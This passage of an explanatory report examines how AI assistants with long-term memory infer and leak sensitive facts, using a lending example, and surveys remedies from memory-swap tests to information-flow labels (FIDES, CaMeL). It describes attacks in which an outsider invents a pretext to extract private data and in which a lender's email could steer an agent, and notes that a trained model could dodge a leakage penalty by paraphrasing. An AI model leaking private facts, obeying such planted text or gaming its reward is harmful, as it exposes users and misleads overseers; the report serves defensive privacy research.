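Even the ads a person has seen contain clues about that person. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred education with 51% accuracy and employment with 53%, compared with 34% and 38% for human judges. Neither could infer income reliably. The employment result is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the most common answer was right 57% of the time in a related test in the same paper.

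*Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), a systematic review, describes models that identify signs of depression in social media posts and medical records. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cautions that such psychological measurements need validation before clinical use. The evidence on inferring personality is also limited, since most evaluations have used synthetic text or labels from crowd workers, according to *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025). But a lender doesn't need a doctor's level of accuracy. In the worked example, the guess that someone with the late-night pattern has a gambling problem is wrong 76% of the time, yet it still improves the forecast.

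Requests to an assistant are just as informative. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help writing an email to ask for sick leave. A model can infer something about the user's job, health and relationship with the manager from that request. The researchers showed 18 people 215 inferences from their own ChatGPT histories. Participants were more curious than distressed, but much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the provider doing so. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that tools that remove names and places do little to prevent this kind of inference.

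Long-term memory also lets a model combine facts from different conversations. A user might mention the date of an appointment in one session and its booking code in another, and a directory in a third might show that the code belongs to a counselling programme. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 histories in which no single session reveals the sensitive fact, so someone reviewing the notes one at a time would have found nothing to delete. They then gave a small Qwen model an ordinary task and told it not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. The model stated the complete fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases across six memory systems, and in 22.9% when it had the full history.

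### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ban known proxies, as GINA does by protecting family history along with test results. A list of banned proxies is easy to write and works against people who discriminate deliberately, but it is never complete. If a law banned the use of late-night spending, a model might rely on cash withdrawals instead. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that a ban can also make decisions less accurate, because a proxy such as a postcode may itself be relevant to a lending decision.

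Lawmakers can instead list the only inputs that a company may use. Under the US Affordable Care Act, health insurers may vary prices only by the number of people covered, area, age and smoking. This leaves a model very little to build a proxy from. It also makes prices less accurate. Prince and Schwarcz report that some insurers' costs outpaced their revenue, and that insurers found other ways to attract healthy customers, such as targeted marketing. They doubt that the approach suits loans, because it works best where nearly everyone has to buy the product. An approved list also needs fixed fields, because a free-text field such as a cover letter or an agent's summary can contain anything.

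A regulator could also require a plausible explanation of how each input affects risk. In 2019 New York adopted such a rule for life insurers that use outside data. It would stop an insurer from using visits to a Huntington's support site, since visiting a website doesn't affect how long someone lives. Some models use as many as 70,000 variables, so Prince and Schwarcz suggest examining only the most influential. The main weakness is that plausible explanations are easy to invent. A lender could argue that late-night spending shows poor self-control, which leads to missed payments.

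Outcome testing compares how a system treats different groups, so it can reveal a proxy that nobody had thought of. Suppose the lender refuses 30% of applicants with the late-night pattern and 10% of those without it. It will then refuse 22% of people with gambling problems and 12% of everyone else. US mortgage lenders already report data on applications by race, sex and income, which has helped researchers find discrimination.

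But the lender cannot calculate the 22% unless it knows who has a gambling problem, which the firewall is supposed to hide. When auditors lack data on race, they sometimes estimate it from surnames and addresses, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines the errors in this method. Surnames can't be used to estimate who has a gambling problem, and using spending would require the same profiling that the firewall should prevent. *Private Again* (2026) identifies a similar dilemma with agents that hide their users' identities from sellers, which removes both the data needed to discriminate and the evidence needed to prove discrimination.

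A gap between groups may also have a legitimate cause, such as larger debts. An auditor can check for a proxy by adding the protected fact to the model and seeing whether the weight on the suspect variable changes, as *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains. In the worked example, the weight on late-night spending would fall to zero.

Prince and Schwarcz describe removing the proxy by the same method, which economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published in 2011. The lender trains its model with the forbidden fact included, then uses the population average for that fact for every applicant when making predictions. Here, the model would predict a 4.8% chance of default for everyone. This method also needs the protected data, and it lets the lender see how profitable breaking the rule would be.

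Outcome tests can miss harm earlier in the decision process. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulated loan decisions by several agents and found that signs of interrupted income lowered intermediate scores and led to extra scrutiny, which approval rates alone may not show. Even a proven gap in outcomes may be legal. GINA allows no claims over unequal effects, and Colorado's insurance law permits unequal effects that insurance losses justify. Where the law does allow such claims, Prince and Schwarcz expect most cases against proxies to fail, because a lender can show that the proxy helps it predict losses.

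### The memory-swap test

Testing Ruth's own assistant is easier in one respect, because testers can invent a user and write the protected fact into memory themselves. In a memory-swap test, they run the same task many times with two memories that differ only in that fact, then compare the distributions of outputs. Let m₁ be a memory that includes panic attacks, and m₀ the same memory with a neutral fact in their place. For task t, the assistant passes if

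P(y | m₁, t) = P(y | m₀, t) for every output y.

Testers can't compare every possible text, so they choose features that matter, such as whether a list of job openings includes a sales job. Suppose one appears in 62% of lists with m₀ but only 41% with m₁. With 200 runs of each memory, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 points, so the panic attacks almost certainly affected the list. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take about 5,000 runs of each. Looking only for mentions of the fact is not enough. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that routine outputs can vary with a remembered health or financial fact without mentioning it.

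The memory-swap test adapts noninterference, an older idea from computer security. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) considers a computer shared by several groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if its commands have no effect on what the other group can see. This holds if deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands leaves the second group's output unchanged. In the memory-swap test, the protected fact replaces the first group's commands, and the employer or lender replaces the second group.

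Goguen and Meseguer's definition assumes that the same commands always produce the same output, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) therefore requires equal output distributions in its version of noninterference, so testers have to demonstrate a violation statistically. They also have to decide which tasks the fact may affect. If Ruth's assistant hides a casino promotion because of her gambling, the difference in output between the two memories benefits her.

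*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to a memory swap. Fifteen models answered questions about other people's emotions with the user's profile in memory. Each profile had an advantaged and a disadvantaged version, and neither should have changed the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80.1% with the advantaged profiles, 77.4% with the disadvantaged ones and 90.9% without a profile. Deleting a fact is therefore a poor swap, because the result may partly reflect the effect of having any memory at all. The experiment also changed many facts at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

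*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the effects of a test's set-up can be about as large as the demographic bias the test is meant to measure. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites evidence that instructions against bias worked in simple hiring tests but stopped working once researchers added realistic detail. Testers should therefore repeat the swap with different wordings and realistic memories.

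### How an assistant can pass while proxies remain

Suppose a lender's agent ignores any note about gambling but, like the lender above, refuses 30% of applicants with the late-night pattern and 10% of those without it.

| Comparison | Refused, gambling problem | Refused, no gambling problem | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the note in a memory with the pattern | 30% | 30% | None |
| Swap the note in a memory without the pattern | 10% | 10% | None |
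| Compare all applicants | 22% | 12% | 10 points |

The agent passes the memory-swap test perfectly, yet it refuses people with gambling problems almost twice as often as other people. The swap changes the gambling note but not the spending, though the two tend to go together in real life. A lender that had already deleted the note would pass automatically, because there would be nothing to swap.

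The same problem affects Ruth's assistant. Testers could replace her father's diagnosis with a note that he is healthy, but both versions of the memory might still mention a Huntington's support group and the cost of nursing care. If the model infers the disease from those notes, its output may be the same in both cases. An assistant can thus pass the test more easily when its memory contains more traces of the protected fact, because changing one note makes less difference. Goguen and Meseguer said explicitly that their approach did not cover people who infer forbidden information from permitted information, which they called the aggregation problem.

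A stricter test would also change the notes from which a model could infer the fact. Testers could find these notes with a method like Khan and colleagues', then check whether a separate model can still guess the fact from what remains. If it guesses no better than it would from the base rate alone, such as 5% for a gambling problem, the memory probably contains few usable proxies. Testers would also need to check combinations of notes, because Yang and colleagues found that removing the clues connecting separate notes could change whether a model stated the sensitive fact, even when all the parts of that fact were still visible.

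Some proxies are also facts that the recipient is entitled to know. If Ruth had never gambled, she would not owe $11,000. If the testers remove the debt along with the gambling, an agent that properly considers debts will fail the test. If they leave it in, the debt may still hint at the gambling. They can't choose between these versions until someone decides what a lender may learn from a debt.

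## Filters, instructions and training that rely on the model's judgement

The simplest way to build a firewall into Ruth's assistant is to let a language model decide what a lender may learn about her. A developer can instruct the assistant to be discreet, put a second model in front of its memory, group the memory by domain, or train the assistant on examples of good and bad disclosure.

### Instructions about what to say

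An instruction can tell the model to leave certain facts out of its reply, but the model still reads the whole memory. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) tested such an instruction in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, a study of how memory changes what users reveal. They built 300 simulated users, each from one respondent's record in a 2024 US Census Bureau survey. Every user had 24 attributes, including age, income, occupation, citizenship, disability and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, who each brought 80 everyday requests to assistants running on four different models.

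After each conversation, the assistant's model wrote a summary. In one version of the experiment, the assistant could read its earlier summaries. In the other, the software stored them but the assistant never saw them. Every five conversations, the model read all the summaries and guessed the user's attributes. For N users,

leakage = (1/N) × Σ over users Σ over attributes of w × c,

where c is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The weights w add up to 1 and are lower for attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. After 80 conversations, leakage averaged 59% with memory and 53% without.

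Both versions stored the same kind of summary, so memory must have changed the conversations. Suppose Ruth mentions a month-end deadline. In a later conversation, the assistant offers tips for people who work in accounts, and she replies that the builders keep losing their receipts. The assistant now has a record of her occupation and industry, although it never asked about either. In the simulations, 38% of replies written with memory carried forward something from an earlier conversation. Users often confirmed it or didn't object, and the next summary recorded it again.

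This loop reinforces itself. Kaneko and colleagues continued the simulations for ten conversations while another model deleted the assistant's mentions of some attributes. The simulated users then disclosed 37 of every 1,000 targeted attributes for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 others. This reduction was 2.3 times what the deletions' effect on the next message would predict.

Users can't easily escape the loop, because correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer. Refusing to discuss the subject can also reveal it. In runs where users avoided stating their attributes, the model correctly identified uninsured users 41% of the time when they had refused to discuss insurance, and 27% when they had not. For insured users, accuracy was 71% with a refusal and 90% without one. The model seems to have treated refusal as a sign that the user was uninsured, much as insurers assume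 the worst about people who stay silent when unravelling sets in. However, the simulated users chose when to refuse, so the refusals may not have caused the whole shift.

Results were in the same direction in a pilot with eight real people, who used an assistant whose memory was switched on and off every five conversations. For all eight, the model inferred more attributes for the first time while memory was on than while it was off. For seven, it correctly inferred at least one attribute that they did not remember stating.

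The instruction was not to state the listed attributes, assume them or ask the user to confirm them, unless the user raised them in the current conversation. The assistant could still use what the user had previously asked for, tried or preferred. Kaneko and colleagues compared this instruction with blocking users' messages and with software that rewrites text to remove identifying clues. The table shows averages for two of the models, with quality rated from 1 to 5. Coherence is how well a reply fits what the user said in earlier conversations.

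| Control | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence | Replies that mention an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Memory, no control | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% |
| Block messages that state an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 | 44% |
| Block messages that state or hint at one | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 32% |
| Anonymise the user's messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% |
| Anonymise the stored summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% |
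| Instruct the assistant | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% |

The instruction removed the leakage that memory had added and kept most of the gain in quality. Anonymising removed more leakage, but also much of the assistant's ability to build on earlier conversations. The stricter blocking filter is only a benchmark, because it requires the user's true attributes as input.

Even with the instruction, the summaries revealed about half of the attributes. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferred 56% to 60% from the same records. The instruction also relies on a list that doesn't include debt, gambling or grief.

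The privacy prompts in CIMemories were less successful, but the two studies measure different things. CIMemories tested messages to outsiders, which had to include some personal facts and leave out others, so a blanket ban would have removed necessary facts too. Kaneko and colleagues measured what builds up in the assistant's own records. Their assistant was talking to the user, who already knows her own age and income, so it could avoid mentioning them with little loss. Their result suggests that instructions can make an assistant learn less about Ruth, which is closer to an acquisition rule, but it doesn't show that the assistant would keep her betting out of a loan application.

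More structured instructions can help with outgoing messages. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which has the model list every information flow in a task by Nissenbaum's five parameters. The model then marks each flow "allow" or "withhold" and gives a reason before writing the message. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark of agents that send emails and use other tools, PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leakage from 33% to 8%. It was less effective in longer tasks. When OpenAI's o3 worked with three live tools, it leaked 16.7% of the time with PrivacyChecker, compared with 28.6% under a general privacy prompt.

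### A second model in front of the memory

A data minimiser is a separate model that selects what the main agent may see. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) describes one designed to stop outsiders from tricking an agent into revealing more than a task needs. In one example, a restaurant taking a booking claims that aliens have invaded and that the user's age is needed to save the Earth. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of private facts when the outsider simply asked for them, but only 45% when the outsider invented a reason.

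Their minimiser receives the user's task and stored data, and selects the facts the task needs. It never sees the outsider's messages. A second model reads those messages but receives only the selected facts, so no story can make it reveal the rest. With this design, the agent withheld 97% of private facts under the same attack. If the outsider has a good reason to ask for more, as a doctor might, the agent can ask the user for permission.

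The minimiser depends heavily on how well the user describes the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a broad domain, such as "recommend", instead of a specific task, the share of private facts withheld fell from 97% to 69%. Removing a fact also leaves its proxies in place, and the second model could sometimes guess a user's name or gender from an email address. The test was fairly easy because each invented user had 26 labelled fields, whereas an assistant's memory of Ruth is mostly prose.

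In *MINIM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small minimiser that runs on the user's device, so the AI provider never receives the data the minimiser filters out. It scores each element on the screen from 0 to 10 for sensitivity and for how necessary it is to the task. It removes unnecessary elements, replaces necessary but sensitive ones with placeholders, and keeps the others. Training penalised mistakes about necessity more heavily when the element was sensitive and irrelevant. The minimiser leaked about a tenth of the sensitive information that the full screen would have revealed.

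Most of the secrets planted in the test were things like login codes, which are easy to recognise as irrelevant. Ruth's debts are sensitive, but a loan form has to include them, and the lender can't use a placeholder because it needs the amount.

Goel and colleagues argue that the memory system should do the filtering, because an agent trying to finish a task will use any information that helps. A user may also connect several agents to one memory, and without a common gate, the least careful agent determines how safe her information is. Their gate, which releases only what a task needs, roughly halved the share of forbidden details that reached the final message.

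### Memory grouped by domain

Grouping is a much lighter change, in which a model sorts the stored facts under headings such as health, finance and employment, and the assistant still reads all of them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested this in August 2026 on seven models with PersistBench, which checks whether facts from one domain distort answers in another. Eleven fixed headings reduced the failure rate by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Letting the sorting model add its own headings, such as "family", reduced it by 8.8 points and slightly improved the assistants' use of relevant memories. Dividing each heading into subheadings reduced the failure rate by only 4.2 points.

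Showing the model only those memories whose wording resembled the question cut failures much further, from 56.2% to 24.4%. But the assistants then failed to use relevant memories properly in 71.3% of cases, up from 23.3%.

Headings work best when each fact belongs to one domain. Ruth's gambling debt belongs to both finance and health, so whichever heading it goes under, the model can still connect it to the other domain. The test also used short memories of at most about 16 facts per question. Grouping facts under headings hardly affected sycophancy, which stayed at around 95%.

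### Training on examples

Developers can try to train an assistant to judge which facts to share. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on about 700 synthetic tasks, each with facts to share and facts to withhold. The model reasons about which facts fit the task and then answers. Software rewards it for including the required facts and penalises it for including the forbidden ones, so over many attempts the model learns to score better.

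On PrivacyLens, the training cut leakage by 17 to 19 points in three of the four models that Microsoft lists, with little change in helpfulness. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did not improve. It leaked less than the others to begin with but was also by far the least helpful.

The reward checks for exact strings of text, so a model could avoid the penalty by writing "trouble with her nerves" instead of "panic attacks". Tamber and colleagues replaced it with a judge model that reads people's comments on two sample answers to a task before it scores new ones. They trained three small models with each reward and counted the answers that neither leaked anything nor omitted anything important. For an Nvidia model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, this share rose from 19% to 22% with the string-matching reward and to 33% with the judge model. GPT-5.5 reached 63% without this training, so training a small model did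 not make up for the difference in ability.

Other successors change how the model learns. *It Takes Two* trains the model on Lan and colleagues' tasks and also gives it explanations of why each fact is or isn't appropriate to share. *PrivAct* (2026) trains teams of agents to prefer answers that leak less. Like the other training methods, it requires access to the model's weights, so an outside company couldn't use it on a closed model.

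Later training can also undo what a model has learned about privacy. *Privacy Collapse (2026)* reports that training models to be more helpful with ordinary office tasks weakened their privacy judgement on the CIMemories and PrivacyLens benchmarks, even though the tasks weren't meant to teach them to leak private information. A provider would therefore have to repeat its privacy tests after every update.

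### Leakage removed and usefulness lost

The table compares results before and after each control. The tests differ, so the change within a row means more than a comparison between rows.

| Control | Study | Leakage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to mention attributes | Kaneko and colleagues | Attributes inferred: 58% to 53% | Coherence: 4.5 to 4.2 out of 5 |
| General privacy prompt, GPT-5.5 | Tamber and colleagues | Answers that leak: 23% to 15% | Answers that omit something needed: 18% before and after |
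| Data minimiser, Gemini Ultra, no attack | Bagdasarian and colleagues | Private facts revealed: 6% to 3% | Appropriate facts shared: 99% to 89% |
| Gate on memory | Goel and colleagues | Forbidden details revealed: 35% to 17% | Helpful messages: 75% to 70% |
| Headings, including new ones | *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* | Distorted answers: 56% to 47% | Relevant memories not properly used: 23% to 21% |
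| Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 14B | Lan and colleagues | Leakage: 53% to 34% | Helpfulness: 2.37 to 2.30 out of 3 |
| Training with human comments, Qwen3 8B | Tamber and colleagues | Answers that leak: 75% to 41% | Answers that omit something needed: 41% to 49% |

The minimiser looks like a poor trade-off here because it reduces usefulness by 10 points and leakage by only 3. It is much more valuable when an outsider is trying to extract information.

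The better controls roughly halve leakage. For an assistant that writes every day, that only about doubles the time before a leak becomes likely.

### Reading the secret and guessing the norm

In all of these designs, a model has to read Ruth's secret to decide whether to withhold it. When the design relies on an instruction, headings or training, the same model also writes the message, so a single misjudgement discloses the secret. Reasoning about the secret also creates another copy of it. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers*, warn that the text a model writes while reasoning is hard to control and can leak private information to outsiders. For example, a note such as "do not mention her father's Huntington's" reveals the diagnosis to anyone who can read the log.

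A minimiser keeps a secret away from the model that talks to outsiders, but it has to read everything itself. AirGapAgent's protection also depends on the stored data being trustworthy. If the assistant saves a lender's email to memory, the lender's words can still reach the minimiser. Fixed access rules and data labels can block a fact without interpreting it, but someone has to assign the labels correctly.

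The model also has to guess what is appropriate, often from little information. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) identifies ambiguous context as a crucial barrier to good privacy judgements. When Bagdasarian and colleagues had Gemini Ultra label their 208 test questions 25 times, its answers varied only on whether to tell a pharmacist about family medical history when booking a flu vaccine. But it also consistently gave the odd answer that a job applicant should share holiday preferences, on the grounds that the employer might need them to plan shifts.

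People don't provide a clear standard either, since Tamber and colleagues' annotators disagreed with one another. AI judges also disagree about leaks. Four of them averaged 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their average rose to 0.71 after they read human annotations. The judges became more consistent, but they still couldn't learn from the annotations what Ruth herself would want.

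AirGapAgent asks the user what to share. This would let her disclose her panic attacks when she requests an adjustment at work, even if most annotators would have withheld that information. But asking her doesn't protect her from lenders that offer a discount in exchange for consent.

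## Separating memory by rules the model cannot override

A model can't reveal a fact that it never receives. Ordinary software can control which facts about Ruth reach the model and which of the model's messages are sent, much as a file server checks whether someone may open a folder. The software applies the same rules however relevant a fact seems and however good the lender's excuse is. But someone still has to decide what the rules allow, and the software has to keep track of facts as the agent summarises, combines and copies them.

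### Separate stores in ChatGPT and Claude

The crudest rule separates a whole group of conversations from the rest. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes a "project-only" memory setting. Chats in the project can't use saved memories or conversations from elsewhere, and chats elsewhere can't use anything from the project. If Ruth discusses her father's disease only in such a project, the model won't have that information when she writes a cover letter in a chat outside it.

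Other settings separate memory only partly. Each Claude project has its own memory, but according to Anthropic's *How can I create and manage projects?*, Claude also reads the user's general memory there and can use the project's memory in ordinary chats. To keep the two separate, the user has to turn off "Use account memory". OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes two kinds of temporary chat. Neither creates memories, but the personalised kind reads existing ones.

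| Setting | Can it read memory from other chats? | Can other chats read it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT project, project-only memory | No | No |
| ChatGPT project, default memory, personal plans | Yes, except from sealed projects | Yes, except in sealed projects |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, personalised | Yes | Only if the user saves it |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, unpersonalised | No | Only if the user saves it |
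| Claude project, default | Yes, except from other projects | Yes, except in other projects |
| Claude project, account memory off | No | No |
| Claude chat with memory off | No | Yes, through search |
| Claude incognito chat | No | No |

The last column matters most for keeping a fact away from a lender. The original ChatGPT Health blocked only that direction. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* explains that health conversations could use context from ordinary chats, but health information never flowed back into those chats. Ruth could have received advice that took account of her job without her health information being used in her job applications. According to OpenAI, this restriction now applies only in a project that holds users' earlier health chats.

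Even a sealed project is not fully isolated. Users can connect apps such as Google Drive to it, and ChatGPT "may" ask for confirmation before an app searches outside the project. ChatGPT can also use earlier conversations for limited safety purposes, even in an unpersonalised temporary chat. Users cannot seal every project at once, so Ruth has to choose the setting for each one and remember to have each conversation in the right place.

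A sealed project creates a bigger problem for the loan application because it hides everything in it. If Ruth has discussed her gambling debts there, an assistant working outside the project can't tell the lender how much she owes. The lender needs to know the amount but not the cause, so the software has to control access to each fact separately.

### Permission before context

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for agents that talk with several people on their owner's behalf. All memories stay in one shared system, and software checks each of them before the model runs:

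1. When the agent records a fact, the software attaches the list of people who were in the conversation, including the owner.
2. When a new message arrives, the software reads from the channel's own records who can see the reply.
3. It admits a stored fact only if every current viewer is on that fact's list.
4. If the records are missing or contradictory, it assumes that anyone might be watching and admits only public facts.
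5. It then assembles the model's text from the admitted facts.

A fact F may enter conversation C only if V(C) ⊆ Aud(F), where V(C) is the set of current viewers and Aud(F) is the fact's original audience. Suppose Ruth and her sister discuss their father's illness in a chat with the assistant. The assistant can draw on that chat when talking with either sister, but not in a group that includes Ruth's manager. Removing the manager may make more facts available, but never fewer. The rule also limits planted information. If the manager tricks the assistant into storing a false note during a conversation with Ruth and others, the note can mislead the people in that conversation but can't reach anyone else.

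Liu tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios. No forbidden fact entered the model's text, every permitted fact did, and in all 16 cases where the viewer was unclear, the system fell back to public facts. With the check turned off, forbidden facts got through in all 79 scenarios. As Liu acknowledges, the design guarantees that no forbidden fact gets through while the check is on, so the test mainly shows that the software implements the rule correctly across recent messages, long-term summaries and a database of people and their relationships. A direct search of that database gives the same "not found" reply for a forbidden entry as for one that doesn't exist, so the reply doesn't reveal whether the entry exists.

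This rule separates memory by audience, not by the type of decision. When Ruth asks for help with a loan application, she is the only viewer, so the software lets everything through. The model can then mention her panic attacks in the draft. If the software counted the lender as a viewer, it would block every fact the lender wasn't there to hear, including Ruth's salary.

A firewall could apply Liu's test to purposes instead of people. Each fact would carry a list of the purposes the agent may use it for. The list for Ruth's salary might be lending, insurance and hiring, and the list for her father's illness only health. The software would admit a fact only if the current task's purpose was on that fact's list.

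### Labels that follow the data

A check on stored facts doesn't cover what the agent picks up while it works, such as an email from the lender or a list of bank transactions. Information-flow control labels data by source or sensitivity and uses fixed rules to block actions that would send the data to a destination not permitted for its label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in an agent system called FIDES.

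Each piece of data has a label listing who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, only people who may read both may read the result. If Ruth and her lender may read her debts, and Ruth and her doctor may read her health notes, only Ruth may read a paragraph that draws on both. A second label records whether the data is trusted, and anything that draws on untrusted text is also untrusted. The software can't tell which words in a prompt influenced the model, so the reply inherits the restrictions on everything in the prompt.

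Before each tool call, such as sending an email or submitting a form, the software checks the labels against the destination and blocks the call if any recipient isn't a permitted reader. It can also require that a consequential action be based only on trusted data, so an email asking for Ruth's full medical history couldn't make the agent send it.

The simplest version of this design soon becomes unusable, because one restricted item makes the rest of the conversation restricted too. FIDES can therefore store such an item in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. If the task requires information from the variable, a separate model with no tools can read the contents and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The rules can permit a short answer where they would block free text, because a single word leaves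 little room for hidden instructions. However, a one-word answer can still reveal Ruth's secret, since "yes" is enough to tell a lender that she gambles.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model sees the user's request and writes a short program for the task. Another model, which has no tools, reads outside material and extracts values from it. Ordinary software runs the program, records each value's sources and permitted readers, and applies a policy before each tool call. A lender's email can change a value in the program but can't add a step to it.

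CaMeL may detect a forbidden step only after the agent has done most of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole program before it runs. Suppose the rule is that no loan form goes out until Ruth has approved it. The software maps every path the program could take, and if one submits the form without her approval, it returns that path to the model for repair. The check treats repeated steps cautiously, so it can also reject some safe programs.

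### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks for agents. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
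| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Label checks halved the ordinary agent's average, and FIDES recovered only some of the loss. Part of the loss is intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so current models would probably lose less. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on the same benchmark much more vaguely, as "comparable".

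These figures are only a rough guide to the trade-offs of protecting Ruth, because in the tests FIDES hid data from the model when it was untrustworthy, not because it was confidential. Her assistant would need to hide many facts that are reliable but confidential.

FIDES stops secrets from travelling inside a message, but a secret can still affect which actions the agent takes. If the assistant reads Ruth's health notes and therefore never opens a sales firm's application form, there is no tool call to block. A memory-swap test could detect that influence. Costa and colleagues considered the stricter standard behind that test, noninterference, but rejected it because it would forbid almost any outward action after the agent had read something confidential.

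### Conflict walls

An older approach restricts which combinations of files a person may open. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), David Brewer and Michael Nash formalised a rule for financial consultants who advise competing companies. At first, a consultant may open any client's file. Once she opens one oil company's file, she can no longer open those of rival oil companies, but she can still open a bank's.

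Under a second rule, someone who has read two companies' confidential files can't write in either. Suppose the consultant has read the files of an oil company and a bank. If she could write in the bank's file, she might copy the oil company's secrets there, and a colleague who advises a rival oil company could read them. The rule exempts information that has been stripped of anything identifying the company.

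For a persistent agent, a task can take the place of the consultant, and files and forms that should be kept apart can take the place of the rivals. A single task could then open Ruth's health notes or work on job applications, but not both. Nobody would have to decide whether each health fact belonged in each letter. The wall can also reset after each task, whereas a human consultant remembers what she has read.

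The reset works only if the writing rule applies too. If a task that read both health and financial notes could save a summary to general memory, the next task that handles a job application could read it there. Under Brewer and Nash's rule, the first task could not save anything to either store, so the assistant would lose some useful work.

The wall would also stop Ruth from asking her employer for an adjustment for her panic attacks, since that request needs information from both sides. She would need a way to open the wall for one message.

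### Ruth's loan application with a labelled memory

Suppose the lender's form asks for Ruth's salary, her total debts and a sentence on why she wants the loan. Her agent combines purpose lists with labels like those in FIDES. When she opens the form, the software sets the purpose to lending. The model can't change this setting, because if it could, a cleverly worded email might cause it to.

| What the agent holds | Permitted purposes | What happens |
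|---|---|---|
| Salary and employer | Lending, insurance, hiring | The model reads them and fills in the form |
| Credit balances | Budgeting, or lending with her approval | Software adds them up and asks Ruth to release the total |
| Bank transactions, including betting payments | Budgeting | The model can't read them |
| A note that she owes $11,000 after online betting | Personal advice | The software blocks the whole note |
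| Her father's diagnosis and her panic attacks | Health | The software blocks them |

The note about betting contains the figure the lender needs, but the software can't safely separate that figure from the rest of the sentence. It gets the total from the credit balances instead. The total keeps their label, so the software shows Ruth the figure and the lender's name before releasing it. Her approval covers only that figure, for that lender, on that form. She should still check the figure, because OpenAI warns that the credit figures in ChatGPT come from the latest Experian report, which may not include a recent payment.

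The model then writes that she wants to consolidate her debts. It can't mention the betting or her father because neither is in the text it was given. The software checks the label on every field once more before the form goes out.

The lender may then offer a lower rate to applicants whose assistants confirm that they have made no betting payments. This takes only a one-word answer, and Ruth may be tempted to approve it. The software can still block it if the rule for betting data never allows release, though Ruth could answer the lender herself. Labels help less if the lender insists on complete bank statements, which include the betting payments. The agent must then either release the statements or abandon the application.

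### Mixed summaries and spreading labels

Labels are easiest to assign by source. Data from a connected bank account can automatically carry a financial label, and Costa and colleagues could infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients. Ruth's messages have no such marker. A single message might cover her debts, her panic attacks and her father, so she or a model has to label it. If a model mistakenly labels her panic attacks as work information, the software will apply the rules for work information to them.

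Summaries are harder to label. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's improved memory as a broader summary that it continually updates. If one paragraph says that Ruth is anxious, in debt and worried about her father, no single label suits it. Liu had the same problem with summaries that combined facts from several audiences without recording where each fact came from. The software withheld them from everyone except the owner, which is safe but also withholds the harmless parts. Anthropic says Claude saves separate topics as the user chats. These should be easier to label, although a topic such as "money" could still contain both a debt and its cause.

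Even correct labels can spread until they block nearly everything. Suppose 10% of Ruth's notes carry a health label, and her assistant writes each new note after reading five existing ones chosen at random. A new note inherits the label if any of the five has it, which happens 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If the assistant then writes more notes, each based on five of the new ones, about 93% of them will have the label. It could hardly use these latest notes for anything except health.

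Costa and colleagues describe one remedy: identifying which messages influenced a reply and generating it again from those alone, so that the new reply inherits fewer restrictions. Asking Ruth to release individual facts also helps, but people stop reading approval requests when they get too many.

### Deleted facts that survive in copies

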